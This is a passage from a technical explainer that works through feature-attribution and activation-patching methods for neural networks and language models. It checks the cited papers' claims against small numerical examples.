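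Srinivas and Fleuret can display the result as a picture because the bias terms of a convolutional layer form a grid, like the pixels of an image. They take absolute values, rescale each grid, enlarge it to the size of the image and add all the grids to a map of gradient times input. The final map, which they call FullGrad, no longer adds up to the output, because the processing discards signs and changes magnitudes.

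When the lowest-scoring pixels in photographs were blacked out, the network's output changed less if FullGrad had assigned the scores than if the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients or Grad-CAM had. An earlier version of the test removed the highest-scoring pixels instead, but several methods then did about as well as random removal, probably because scattered black pixels create sharp edges that confuse the network. In a separate test, the highest-scoring pixels were removed from small photographs and a new network was trained on what was left. Its accuracy fell furthest when FullGrad had chosen the pixels.

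These results support the processed picture more than the exact decomposition. The best processing also depended on the task. A version of FullGrad that kept the signs worked better for turning a handwritten 8 into a 3 by deleting pixels.

### Too few numbers for both

Srinivas and Fleuret needed the extra terms because, as they prove, a map with only one score per input feature cannot have both properties in general. Their result has three premises:

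- The map has D scores for D features.
- Within a linear region the map stays the same, and it depends only on that region's weights w and constant c. They call this weak dependence.
- Some fixed rule recovers the output f(x) from the map and the input x, whatever the function. They call this completeness.

This version of completeness is broader than the usual one. The scores don't have to add up to the output, as long as some rule can compute the output from the scores and the input x. The gradient of a bias-free network qualifies, because multiplying it by x gives the output.

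The proof relies on the fact that a linear function plus a constant has D + 1 parameters, while the map has only D scores. Two different functions on the same region must therefore share a map. Given that map, the recovery rule must return the same output for both functions at every x in the region. But two linear functions with different weights or constants can't agree on a whole region, so no such rule exists. With one feature, for instance, x + 1 and x + 2 both have gradient 1, so the gradient and x don't determine the output.

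The counting step has a small gap, since a single real number can encode two others. For example, interleaving the digits of 0.12 and 0.34 gives 0.1324, from which both can be recovered. The proof needs a further assumption, such as that the scores change continuously with the weights and constants. The gap is harmless in practice, because a score with a second number encoded in every other digit would be unusable.

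In a second version of the theorem, the rule may use the maps at both the input and a baseline, and only has to recover the difference in output between them. The gradients at these two points still don't determine that difference. For example, the functions min(x, 1) and min(x, 1.5) both have slope 1 at x = 0 and slope 0 at x = 2, but one rises by 1 between those points and the other by 1.5. The conflict disappears if the network has no biases or if both points lie in the same linear region.

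### Whether scores should stay constant within a region

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, so it has to violate weak dependence. Srinivas and Fleuret illustrate this with a function that equals x₁ + 3x₂ when both features are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are above 1. They set it to zero everywhere else, which makes it jump at the borders, so no ReLU network could compute it exactly. A continuous function with the same scores on their examples is

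f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 2 ReLU(x₁ − 1) + 3x₂ − 2 ReLU(x₂ − 1).

With baseline (0, 0), the scores are:

| Input | Gradient | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|
| (1.5, 1.5) | [3, 1] | (2.5, 3.5) |
| (2, 2) | [3, 1] | (4, 4) |
| (4, 4) | [3, 1] | (10, 6) |

A quarter of the line from (0, 0) to (4, 4) lies in the first region, where the gradient is [1, 3], and the rest lies in the second, where it is [3, 1]. The average slope for x₁ is therefore 2.5, and multiplying by 4 gives 10. Two-thirds of the line to (1.5, 1.5) lies in the first region, so x₂ gets the higher score. Srinivas and Fleuret find this counter-intuitive because the same formula, 3x₁ + x₂, applies at all three inputs, so the output is more sensitive to x₁ at each of them.

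A shopping bill shows why the scores can reasonably change while the gradient stays the same. Suppose a shop charges 1 for the first kilogram of flour and 3 for each further kilogram, while rice costs 3 for the first kilogram and 1 for each further kilogram. A customer who buys 1.5 kilograms of each pays 2.5 for flour and 3.5 for rice. A customer who buys 4 kilograms of each pays 10 for flour and 6 for rice. Integrated gradients gives exactly these amounts, and the gradient gives the price of the next kilogram. Both customers would pay 3 for another kilogram of flour and 1 for another kilogram of rice, but flour makes up most of the bill only for the second customer.

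Requiring constant scores therefore makes sense for sensitivity but not for contribution. Even for the linear function 3x₁ + x₂, contributions relative to zero rise from (4.5, 1.5) at the first input to (12, 4) at the last. Dividing each score by its feature's value doesn't make the scores constant in the shop example, where the average price of flour is 1.67 for the first customer and 2.5 for the second.

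Constancy is also too easy to achieve, since a map that gives every feature a score of 1 at every input satisfies weak dependence. Yeh and colleagues similarly point out that a constant explanation does best on a measure of how much explanations change between nearby inputs, even though it contains no information about the model.

In the shop example at (4, 4), gradient times input gives scores of 12 for flour and 4 for rice. They add up to the correct total of 16, but the split is wrong because the customer paid 10 for flour. The full gradient shows that the error comes from the bias terms, which are −2 in the ReLU for flour and +2 in the ReLU for rice, so they cancel in the total. Each ReLU uses only one feature, so we can add its bias term to that feature's score and get 12 − 2 = 10 and 4 + 2 = 6, the same as integrated gradients. In most networks a unit combines many features, and there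 is no equally obvious way to divide its bias term among them.

### An exact matrix for one input

Many large language models also leave out biases, although they are not ReLU networks. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or parts of words) and represents each one by a vector called an embedding. Its layers contain three main kinds of nonlinear operation. Attention adds information from other tokens to each token, with weights that depend on the text. Normalization divides a vector by a measure of its size. Gated activations multiply one quantity by another that controls how much of the first passes through.

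*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) writes each of these operations as A(x)x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. Golden runs the model on a text, freezes the attention weights, gates and normalization factors at their values for that text, and differentiates what remains. The result, called the detached Jacobian, has one matrix for each token. Multiplying each matrix by its token's embedding and adding the results reproduces the vector that the model uses to predict the next token.

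The relative error was about one in a million with 32-bit arithmetic and one in a thousand with 16-bit arithmetic. In the journal version, *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, it was below 10⁻¹³ with 64-bit arithmetic, for models with up to 14 billion parameters. Because the error shrinks as precision increases, rounding probably accounts for nearly all of it. The ordinary Jacobian, multiplied by the same embeddings, was far from the model's output.

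One of the gated activations, Swish, shows what freezing does. It computes

Swish(x) = x · sigmoid(x), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)).

At x = 2 the sigmoid equals 0.881, so the output, x · sigmoid(x), is 1.762. Freezing the sigmoid leaves a linear function with slope 0.881. The true slope is 1.091, because raising x also increases the sigmoid.

| | Slope at x = 2 | Slope × 2 | Prediction for x = 2.5 |
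|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen gate | 0.881 | 1.762 | 2.202 |
| True derivative | 1.091 | 2.182 | 2.307 |
| Actual output | | 1.762 | 2.310 |

The frozen slope gives the output at 2 exactly but is off by 0.108 at 2.5. The tangent is off by only 0.003 there, but it needs a constant of −0.420 to match the output at 2. Srinivas and Fleuret would call this constant an implicit bias. Golden removes it by using a slope that is not the derivative.

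The word "locally" in the preprint's title is therefore misleading. Golden acknowledges that the matrix is accurate only at the exact input and changes greatly a short distance away, and the journal version calls the model "pointwise" linear instead. Golden adds that this may matter less for language models, because real texts use a fixed vocabulary and there is little reason to explore embeddings that don't correspond to any token. This is a fair reason not to worry about tiny changes to an embedding, but it doesn't justify using the matrix to predict the effect of replacing one word with another, which is a large change.

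Near-perfect reproduction of the output is also weaker evidence than it seems, because many matrices achieve it. For example, the product x₁x₂ equals 6 at (2, 3). Freezing x₁ gives the slopes [0, 2], and freezing x₂ gives [3, 0]. Either pair, multiplied by the inputs and summed, gives exactly 6, but the first attributes all of it to x₂ and the second all of it to x₁. The true gradient, [3, 2], gives 12.

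Language models contain many such products. Golden freezes the attention weights and lets the information they carry vary. A token that determines where the model attends but contributes little information of its own can therefore have a large effect on the model's output and a small one in the detached Jacobian. Researchers who build attribution graphs also freeze attention, so the same caution applies to their work.

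Golden used the matrices to look for the concepts behind a prediction. For the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", the matrices' main input directions corresponded to words such as "bridge" and "Marin", and their main output directions corresponded to plausible next words such as "most" and "first". Golden also took a matrix computed for "The Golden Gate" and mixed its effect into the middle of a model processing another text. One model then continued "Here is a painting of the" with a description of the Golden Gate Bridge.

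This experiment is more informative than the reconstruction because it applies the matrix to a different input from the one it was computed for. But Golden calls the examples pilot results, shows only three, and does not compare them with steering by the ordinary Jacobian. The examples suggest that the matrix contains usable information about the phrase, but not that it predicts the model's behaviour on other texts.

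Outside language models, Arcadia Science recommends exact linear maps for networks that model gene expression or predict an organism's traits from its genes. In a ReLU network without biases, nothing has to be frozen, and the map is also the true gradient throughout its linear region.

### No better than guessing

Most users want to draw the right conclusion from a score, such as whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and don't need the score to equal the slope. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that complete and linear scores, as defined in the axioms for integrated gradients, can fail to meet even this weaker requirement.

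Three functions of a single feature are enough to show how the proof works. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2.

| Function | Score | Effect of a small increase from x = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| x / 2 | 1 | Output rises |
| 1 − ReLU(1 − x) | 1 | No change |
| 2x − 3 ReLU(x − 1) | 1 | Output falls |

All three functions go from 0 to 1, so completeness requires a score of 1 for each. Someone who knows only the score can't tell them apart. If that person answers "rises" with probability q, they are right about the first function with probability q and about the third with probability at most 1 − q, so these two probabilities add up to at most 1.

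Any way of answering a yes-or-no question from the scores has a lowest chance of being correct among the models for which the answer is yes, and another among those for which it is no. In the theorem, "no better than random guessing" means that these two chances add up to at most 1. Someone who ignores the scores and tosses a coin also achieves a total of 1. A fair coin is right half the time about each function, and a biased coin that always lands on "rises" is right about all the rising functions and none of the falling ones.

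The argument requires a set of models rich enough that we can keep a model's behaviour near the input and change it elsewhere until the scores match. Piecewise-linear functions allow this, so ReLU networks do too. Linear models don't, because their slope is the same everywhere, and dividing a feature's score by the change in that feature gives the slope.

The baseline also has to lie outside the neighbourhood in question. If the baseline were 1.9 instead of 0, the three functions would have scores of 0.05, 0 and −0.1, and the sign would give the right answer each time. With many baselines, changing the function near some distant ones is enough to adjust the total of the scores.

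Linearity extends the argument to many features. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, a linear method can score those functions one at a time. Methods such as integrated gradients also assign a score of zero to features that a function doesn't use, so each feature's score equals the change in its own function. We can swap one feature's function for another from the table without changing the other scores.

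The theorem covers integrated gradients, expected gradients and SHAP, which averages each feature's contribution over every order of adding features and fills in missing ones from background data. It doesn't cover the plain gradient, SmoothGrad or LIME, because they aren't complete in general. The gradient answers the question correctly by definition when the steps are small enough.

Bilodeau and colleagues apply the result to practical tasks, including recourse (finding what a rejected applicant could change to get a different decision) and detecting whether a model relies on a feature it should ignore. They also ran experiments on eight datasets. They recommend defining the task precisely and then running the model repeatedly on the relevant inputs, which can outperform many more complicated attribution methods. For the functions in the table, two runs are enough to answer the question,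 one at 2 and one at 2.1.

This direct approach is hard to beat for questions about one feature, but it takes many more runs when the question involves combinations of features. Testing every combination of five values for each of ten features would take almost ten million runs, so people will still want a summary for such questions.

### From the worst case to ordinary models

The theorem concerns the worst model in each group, which may look nothing like one that training would produce. It therefore doesn't imply that integrated gradients or SHAP does as badly as random guessing on a typical trained model. If the outputs of most models in use rose steadily with each feature, a positive score for a feature above its baseline would usually mean that increasing it further raises the output. The theorem shows that this inference depends on an assumption about the model, which can't be confirmed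 from the scores.

Later papers sometimes omit the theorem's worst-case qualification. In *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), Cheon, Wernerfelt and colleagues write that the theorem shows such methods "perform no better than random guessing". Their argument doesn't need this stronger claim. Lenders often explain a rejection by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, and Cheon and colleagues show that changing those features may not alter the decision. Some applicants receive such a list even though nothing they could change would get them the loan. They propose instead to score each feature by the chance that changing it would lead to approval.

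The newsletter post *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* defends imperfect methods more generally, by comparing them to toasters. Its writer once got an electric shock from touching a toaster's heating element with a spoon, but still thinks toasters are worth having. Likewise, one harmful case doesn't show that an explanation method does more harm than good overall. The post doesn't discuss the theorem, and its writer admits to having only anecdotal evidence that different methods usually agree.

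But it also notes that, in a model that adds a separate function of each feature, plotting the SHAP scores of many inputs against the feature's values traces out that function, apart from a constant. At x = 1.5, 2 and 2.5, the scores are 0.75, 1 and 1.25 for x/2, but 1, 1 and 1 for the one-ReLU network. Together, these scores show that x/2 is rising around x = 2 and the network is flat there, although both have a score of 1 at x = 2. This limits what the theorem rules out, because Bilodeau and colleagues' proof concerns someone who has only the scores for a single input.

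The plot is harder to interpret when features interact, as the post acknowledges, because the same feature value can have different scores in different inputs. Making the plot also requires running the model on many inputs. For a question about one feature at one input, changing that feature and looking at the output is simpler.

Agreement between methods is also weak reassurance because it may come from axioms they share, such as completeness and linearity. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) argues formally that the usual axioms tend to produce similar attributions. In the single-feature examples above, two methods that satisfy both completeness and linearity must agree.

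### Choosing the perturbations first

Yeh and colleagues start from the changes that a user cares about and work out which scores predict their effects best. Let I be a random change to subtract from the input, such as the removal of one feature or a square of pixels. If Φ contains the scores per unit of change, they predict that the output will fall by I · Φ. The infidelity of the scores is the average squared error of that prediction:

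E[(I · Φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²].

This is an ordinary regression problem. Setting the derivative with respect to Φ to zero gives the best scores,

Φ = E[I Iᵀ]⁻¹ E[I (f(x) − f(x − I))],

provided that the changes vary in enough directions for the inverse to exist. The formula closely resembles the one for a linear receptive field, with the user's chosen changes in place of the experimenter's stimuli.

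Several familiar methods solve this problem for particular changes. If the changes are tiny and affect one feature at a time, the best scores approach the gradient. If they remove one feature at a time, the scores give the drop in output from each removal. If the only possible change is from the input to a baseline, any scores whose products with that change satisfy completeness have zero infidelity. Integrated gradients is one of many such solutions, so zero infidelity is no reason to prefer it.

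For the product x₁x₂ at (2, 3), for example, the best scores depend on the question being asked. Each score here is the predicted drop in output when its feature is removed, meaning set to zero.

| Removals to predict | Best scores | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ alone or x₂ alone | 6 and 6 | 0 |
| Both together | Any two numbers that add up to 6 | 0 |
| All three removals, equally often | 4 and 4 | 2 |
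| x₁ alone or x₂ alone, with scores that must add up to 6 | 3 and 3 | 3 |

The last row contains the scores from integrated gradients and SHAP. They give the right total, but they predict that removing either feature causes a drop of 3, when the actual drop is 6. The third row is a compromise, with a smaller error for single removals but an incorrect total. The typical error is as useful as the scores because it measures how much a linear summary leaves out for the chosen changes.

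Yeh and colleagues measured how well different scores predicted the effect of blanking out square patches of an image. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, integrated gradients had an infidelity (lower is better) of 16.03 and gradient times input had 15.99, so averaging along a path gave no advantage over a single gradient for this task. SHAP had 5.78, and scores fitted to the removal of squares had 2.27. The fitted scores were bound to do well because they minimised this quantity.

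They also tested whether lower infidelity helps people. They made images with a picture of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other, and trained one network to rely on the picture and another on the caption. Sixteen people saw explanations of the networks' predictions and had to say which half each network was using.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.55 | 47% |
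| SmoothGrad | 0.38 | 50% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 53% |
| Fitted to removal of either half | 0.00 | 88% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the three standard methods were of almost no use here. The comparison favours the fitted scores, because Yeh and colleagues built the two possible answers into the changes they used. With 32 answers for each method, the small differences among the three standard methods could be due to chance. The experiment is still good evidence that an explanation designed for a specific question can succeed where general-purpose maps fail.

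Someone still has to choose the changes, and the choice can alter the conclusion. In the example of the dishonest bank, every real applicant's taxes were 0.4 times income. An auditor interested in real applicants would change gender alone but income and taxes together. The inverse then doesn't exist, because income and taxes never vary separately, and many sets of scores predict the changes perfectly. Yeh and colleagues suggest using a pseudo-inverse, which selects the smallest of these sets. The resulting scores are about [0.9, 0.09, 0.03] for gender, income and taxes, the same as those from projecting the gradient onto the data surface, and gender again has the largest score. An engineer worried about typing errors would change taxes alone and get −1000, the gradient's entry for taxes.

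## Gradient estimates of interventions inside language models

To study the inside of a language model, researchers often replace the activation of one component (the numbers it passes on) with a specific alternative and measure how the output changes. Each replacement is easy to test exactly, but a model has so many components that researchers often estimate the effects from a gradient instead.

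### Activation patching and its tangent

Activation patching compares two prompts that differ in one respect. For example, a model should continue "The keys on the cabinet" with "are" and "The key on the cabinet" with "is". The researcher chooses a metric, such as the score for "are" minus the score for "is", then runs the model on both prompts and stores the activations. Next, the researcher reruns the model on the first prompt, but replaces one component's activation with its activation from the second prompt. The change in the metric is that component's effect. Some researchers instead patch activations from the first prompt into the run on the second.

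The component can be a whole layer, an attention head (one of several units in a layer that move information between tokens) or a single neuron. Each one requires a separate run of the model. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron activations for a single prompt of 1,024 tokens in Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Averaging over many prompts multiplies the number of runs.

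Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda proposed, replaces these runs with a tangent. If M(a) is the metric as a function of one component's activation a, and a′ is the activation from the other prompt, then

M(a′) − M(a) ≈ (a′ − a) · ∇M(a).

Two forward passes give a and a′ for every component, and one backward pass gives all the gradients, so three passes are enough to compute an estimate for every component on that pair of prompts.

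Suppose M(a) = a² and the swap changes a from 1 to 3.

| Method | Calculation | Change in M |
|---|---|---|
| Exact patching | 9 − 1 | 8 |
| Gradient at the start | 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Gradient at the start plus second-order term | 4 + ½ × 2 × 2² | 8 |
| Gradient at the midpoint | 4 × 2 | 8 |
| Gradient at the end | 6 × 2 | 12 |

Attribution patching gives 4, half the true change of 8. Adding the second-order term or using the midpoint gradient gives the exact change, because the second derivative of a² is constant. For a³, these two methods give 18 and 24 respectively, while the true change is 26.

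In a large model, computing a midpoint gradient for every component is slower, for a single pair of prompts, than measuring the effects directly by exact patching. One backward pass can cover all components only if they all start from the same run. A midpoint gradient puts one head halfway between its two values while everything else starts from the first prompt, so each head needs its own forward and backward pass. Exact patching needs only the forward pass.

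### Saturated attention and cancelling effects

Kramár and colleagues found two common reasons why attribution patching misses important components. The first is saturation in the attention weights, which determine how much a token takes from each other token. If only one token's attention score s changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve, 1 / (1 + exp(−s)), apart from a constant shift in s. If a swap lowers s from 6 to 0, the weight falls from 0.998 to 0.5, but the tangent at 6 is so flat that it predicts a fall of only 0.015.

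They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly after each swap and using the gradient only for the rest of the network. This takes less than two extra forward passes for all the affected components together. In the example, the recomputation gives the exact fall in the weight, but the estimate of its effect on the output is still linear.

The second reason is that a component's direct effect on the output can largely cancel its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 10 and the indirect effect is −9, the total is 1. A 10% error in the indirect effect, making it −9.9, shrinks the estimated total to 0.1.

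To catch these cases, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once for each layer, with the gradient through that layer blocked, and average the absolute values of the estimates. In a three-layer model with the component in the first layer and its indirect effect passing through the second, blocking the first, second and third layers in turn gives estimates of 0, 10 and 0.1. Their formula divides the sum by two rather than three, because blocking the component's own layer always gives zero, so the score is about 5. This is five times the true effect, but it is large enough for the component to be noticed.

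The improved method, AtP*, combines both remedies. Overestimates do little harm in the intended use, because the researcher then patches the highest-scoring components exactly. Kramár and colleagues also patch random groups of the remaining components to put a statistical bound on how large a missed effect could be. In one test on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement came from the attention remedy. Cancellation may not explain every case that the second remedy fixed. Of the three worst misses it corrected in one set of neurons, two had direct effects 5 and 12 times their total effects, but the third had no direct effect.

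### What EAP-IG averages over

Another remedy from 2024, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) introduce it in *Have Faith in Faithfulness* to score the connections between a model's components. Even the small GPT-2 model has 32,491 such connections. Edge attribution patching multiplies the change in the sending component's output by the gradient at the receiving component's input. EAP-IG replaces that gradient with the average gradient over several runs of the model, usually five.

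Each of these runs uses a blend of the two prompts, in which every token's embedding is the same fraction of the way, say 40%, from one prompt to the other. All the activations in the model therefore change together along the path, whereas a patch changes one component and, through it, only the later parts of the model.

EAP-IG can be less accurate than a single gradient for one component's own effect, while still giving that component a reasonable share of the total change from swapping the whole prompt. Suppose the metric is the product ab, and both a and b are 1 on the first prompt and 3 on the second. Patching a alone changes the metric from 1 to 3, and attribution patching predicts this change of 2 exactly. In EAP-IG, b rises along with a as the prompts blend, so the average slope for a is 2 and its score is 4. The scores of a and b add up to 8, which is the change from swapping the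 whole prompt.

Hanna and colleagues were mainly interested in circuits, small sets of components and connections that account for a behaviour. They call a circuit faithful if the model still behaves normally when all the connections outside it carry activations from the second prompt. On six tasks in GPT-2, circuits from EAP-IG were at least as faithful as those from edge attribution patching, though circuits based on exact patching were sometimes more faithful than either. This test changes thousands of connections at once, so it doesn't show that the individual scores are accurate.

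Blending also helps with metrics that start at a minimum, because the blended runs have nonzero gradients. For example, researchers often measure how far a patch moves the model's output probabilities from their normal values. Before the patch, this distance is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

### Curvature from the rest of the network

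Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, ask where the error of attribution patching comes from. Writing δ for a′ − a, Taylor's theorem gives the error as

M(a + δ) − M(a) − δ · ∇M(a) = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ),

where H is the Hessian of the metric with respect to the patched activation, taken at a. The remainder Φ is at most L‖δ‖³/6 in size if H changes at a rate of at most L along the path. Dividing the second-order term by the estimate gives their reliability score:

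|½ δᵀHδ| / |δ · ∇M(a)|.

A score well below 1 suggests that the estimate is trustworthy. For a² the score is 4/4 = 1, and the error is indeed as large as the estimate. For a³ the score is 12/6 = 2, but the error is 20/6 ≈ 3.3 times the estimate because the remainder is also large.

H includes the curvature of everything between the component and the output. If f is a neuron's own activation function and g the rest of the network, the second derivative of g(f(z)) is

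g″(f(z)) f′(z)² + g′(f(z)) f″(z).

The neuron's own curvature, f″, appears only in the last term. An active ReLU has no curvature, but if the rest of the network squares its output, the combined second derivative is 2.

In three model families, Zhang and Wang found that the curvature of the whole downstream network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own, and that the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature made them worse, with errors above 750%. They argue that most of the path after a neuron is linear and so passes on little of its curvature. This could explain the lack of correlation, but not why the total is so much larger. The extra curvature must come from later nonlinear steps, such as attention and normalization.

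Their result shows why repairing a single nonlinear step may not be enough. They present this as a limitation of AtP* too, but AtP* recomputes the attention weights exactly rather than relying on their curvature. They also leave AtP* out of their main accuracy comparison.

The reliability score is a useful but imprecise warning signal. On 3,600 components of Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 40% of them. It caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half, but nearly two-thirds of the flags were false alarms. The score did much better when Zhang and Wang excluded the quarter of components with the smallest effects, for which a relative error means little.

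### Accuracy and cost of the correction

Zhang and Wang correct an estimate by adding ½ δᵀHδ, where H is the Hessian of M at a. They compute Hδ by differentiating δ · ∇M(a), which takes one extra backward pass and avoids computing the full Hessian.

This can overshoot when the swap is large. For the saturating function 1 − exp(−5x), the tangent at 0 predicts a rise of 5 by x = 1, and adding the second-order term changes the prediction to a fall of 7.5. The true change is a rise of 0.993. Dividing the path into five steps and applying the correction at each one gives a rise of 0.79. The bound on the error falls with the square of the number of steps.

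The table gives the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. In the name task, the model must identify which of two people receives something, and in the fact task it must complete a factual statement. Integrated gradients here follows the path of one head at a time, unlike EAP-IG.

| Model | Task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
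|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124M) | Names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Pythia (410M) | Names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Pythia (410M) | Facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5B) | Facts | 41.6 | 35.8 | 32.1 | 32.0 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | Names | 16.5 | 9.1 | 6.6 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-2 (2B) | Facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1 (8B) | Names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – |
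| Llama-3.1 (8B) | Facts | 53.2 | 50.5 | 48.7 | – |
| Gemma-2 (9B) | Facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – |

The task matters more than model size. On names, the five-step correction removes most of the error in every model except Pythia, where the one-step correction more than doubles the error. On facts, every method removes less than a quarter of the error.

The results for facts are puzzling. By completeness, integrated gradients along one head's own path must approach the exact effect as the number of points grows. Either ten points are far too few, or the estimates differ from the measurements for a reason unrelated to curvature. The second seems more likely because two different approximations have almost the same error. More points didn't help on Pythia's name task either, where Zhang and Wang report an error of 18.8% for integrated gradients with about four times the computation.

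By Zhang and Wang's count, the one-step correction takes 2 backward passes per head, while the five-step correction and ten-point integrated gradients each take 10. In nine comparisons at 10 passes, the five-step correction won two and tied seven. Zhang and Wang also report that the correction beat integrated gradients on Pythia's name task with 3.5 times less computation, but that comparison used 35-point integrated gradients. The table shows that the ten-point version did slightly better than the correction with the same number of passes.

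For models with 8 billion parameters or more, they estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task and call this infeasible, while the one-step correction took 2.4 to 28.7 GPU-hours. Integrated gradients needs five times as many backward passes, which can't explain a gap of 20 times or more. They also ran the five-step correction on all four of the larger tasks, although by their count it takes as much compute as the integrated gradients they left out.

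Exact patching is the harder baseline to beat. It takes one forward pass per head, and a backward pass usually takes about twice as long as a forward pass. Patching a particular head is therefore usually faster than spending an extra backward pass on it, and it gives the exact effect.

The correction improved circuit recovery modestly. Zhang and Wang ranked heads by their scores and compared the top heads with those found by exact patching. On a GPT-2 task about which year can follow another, the five-step correction raised the overlap in the top five heads from 70.1% to 83.2%. On the GPT-2 name task, attribution patching already found 95% of the 20 most important heads, and the correction found all of them. One head that exact patching ranked 7th rose from 27th under attribution patching to 12th with the correction, but rankings over all heads hardly changed.

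In a later paper, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the same researchers (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) use exact patching instead of the Hessian. They noticed that on a single prompt, the errors in many components' estimates have the same sign. They patch a small, representative sample of neurons, find the median error, and add it to the estimates of all the untested neurons. They use the remaining exact patches to test the neurons with the largest estimates.

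On Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact tests per layer, this lowered the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same computing time to test only the largest estimates. On a 32-billion-parameter model, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The method also had lower error than the Hessian corrections and integrated gradients on Gemma-2-9B at the settings tested. The sample has to be representative, because using the median error of the largest estimates instead made the results worse in eight of nine settings. Both approaches found nearly all of the ten largest effects on Gemma-2-9B, so the improvement is mostly on smaller effects.

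### Gradients at the midpoint

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, compare gradients taken at the start of a swap with gradients taken at the midpoint. Their test sets contain each pair of prompts in both directions, so averaging the starting gradients amounts to averaging the slopes at the two ends. For a³ between 1 and 3, the average of the end slopes gives an estimated change of 30, and the midpoint slope gives 24. The true change is 26, so the errors are 4 and −2. In theory, the midpoint error is −½ times the error from averaging the end slopes whenever the swap is small enough for higher-order terms to be negligible.

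Results from 13 real models closely matched the prediction. The two errors had opposite signs in 880 of the 882 cases where neither was zero, with a median ratio of −0.52. The midpoint estimate differed from the exact effect by a median of 0.05% to 3.8%, depending on the model.

These errors are much smaller than those Zhang and Wang found, but Tanyel and Ayvaz measured them at the model's last internal state, where only a normalization and the final word scores follow. If most of the error comes from the network after the patch, the tangent should do well there. The main exception, Gemma-2-9B, also fits this explanation. It passes its final scores through an extra squashing function, and the approximation was less accurate for it. Tanyel and Ayvaz left this model out of the counts above after seeing its results.

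### When the loss is near its minimum

Attribution patching can rank components in roughly the wrong order. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) trained five copies of a two-layer transformer to track nested brackets. For each of ten components, McCann replaced the activation with its average and compared the measured rise in the loss with the rise predicted by attribution patching. The correlations for the five copies were −0.22, −0.19, −0.63, 0.11 and 0.59. In Pythia-70m, a small model trained on ordinary text, the correlation was 0.05.

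McCann's explanation is that the gradient of the loss is close to zero once training has converged, so curvature dominates any large change. If a model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9999, its loss is 0.0001. A swap that lowers this probability to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.69, but the tangent gives a rise of only about 0.0009. This explanation fits the bracket models, which were almost always right, but fits Pythia-70m less well, because a small model often gives the correct next word a low probability.

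Integrated gradients did far better, with correlations above 0.9995 for the bracket models and 0.98 for Pythia-70m. As McCann points out, this agreement is expected. McCann moved one component at a time, so completeness makes the score equal to the measured effect, apart from the error of approximating the integral with 32 points.

The negative correlations are a good reason to check attribution patching before relying on it, especially when the metric is a loss that is already near zero. They are weaker evidence about individual heads in large models, because each correlation was computed from ten components, or from six whole layers for Pythia-70m, and removing a whole layer is a very large change. In Zhang and Wang's tests, attribution patching still ranked heads in broadly the right order.

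### One prompt and many prompts

Even a perfect estimate of a patch's effect applies to only one component on one pair of prompts. Suppose again that M(a) = a², and that a goes from 1 to 3 on one pair and from 2 to 4 on another. The exact effects are 8 and 12, but the tangents give 4 and 8. The average estimate is therefore 6 when the average effect is 10, and adding more pairs like these won't reduce the error. Exact patching removes this error, but we still can't infer the effect on other prompts from these two pairs. For example, on a pair where a goes from −3 to −1, the effect is −8.

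Zhang and colleagues found persistent errors of this kind in real models. On factual completion, they measured some heads' average error (the exact effect minus the estimate) on calibration prompts, then added it to those heads' average estimates for new prompts. This cut the error in the averages by 75% to 79%. On the name task, the same procedure raised the error by 52% in one of their two models, so errors measured on some prompts don't always carry over to others.

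Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much exact effects vary across inputs by patching every connection in GPT-2 separately for each input. The standard deviation of a connection's effect was often about half its mean. The gradient estimates often had a standard deviation larger than the mean, so the approximation adds further variation.

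If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts would reduce the standard error to 5% of the mean. But when researchers build a circuit by keeping only the connections with the highest average scores, a small change in the scores can change which connections they keep. Méloux and colleagues repeated the circuit search on new samples from the same data, and on average two of the resulting circuits shared 56% of the connections that appeared in either. Changing the strength of the noise used to corrupt the prompts also changed the circuit, which is less surprising because a larger change to the prompt is a different intervention.

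Larger components give more consistent results across examples. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, used EAP-IG to pick the top 10% of components for each of 1,000 examples of a task. When the components were attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks (the parts of a layer that process each token separately), a median of 88.6% of those picked for one example were also picked for at least half of the others, compared with 3.9% for individual neurons.

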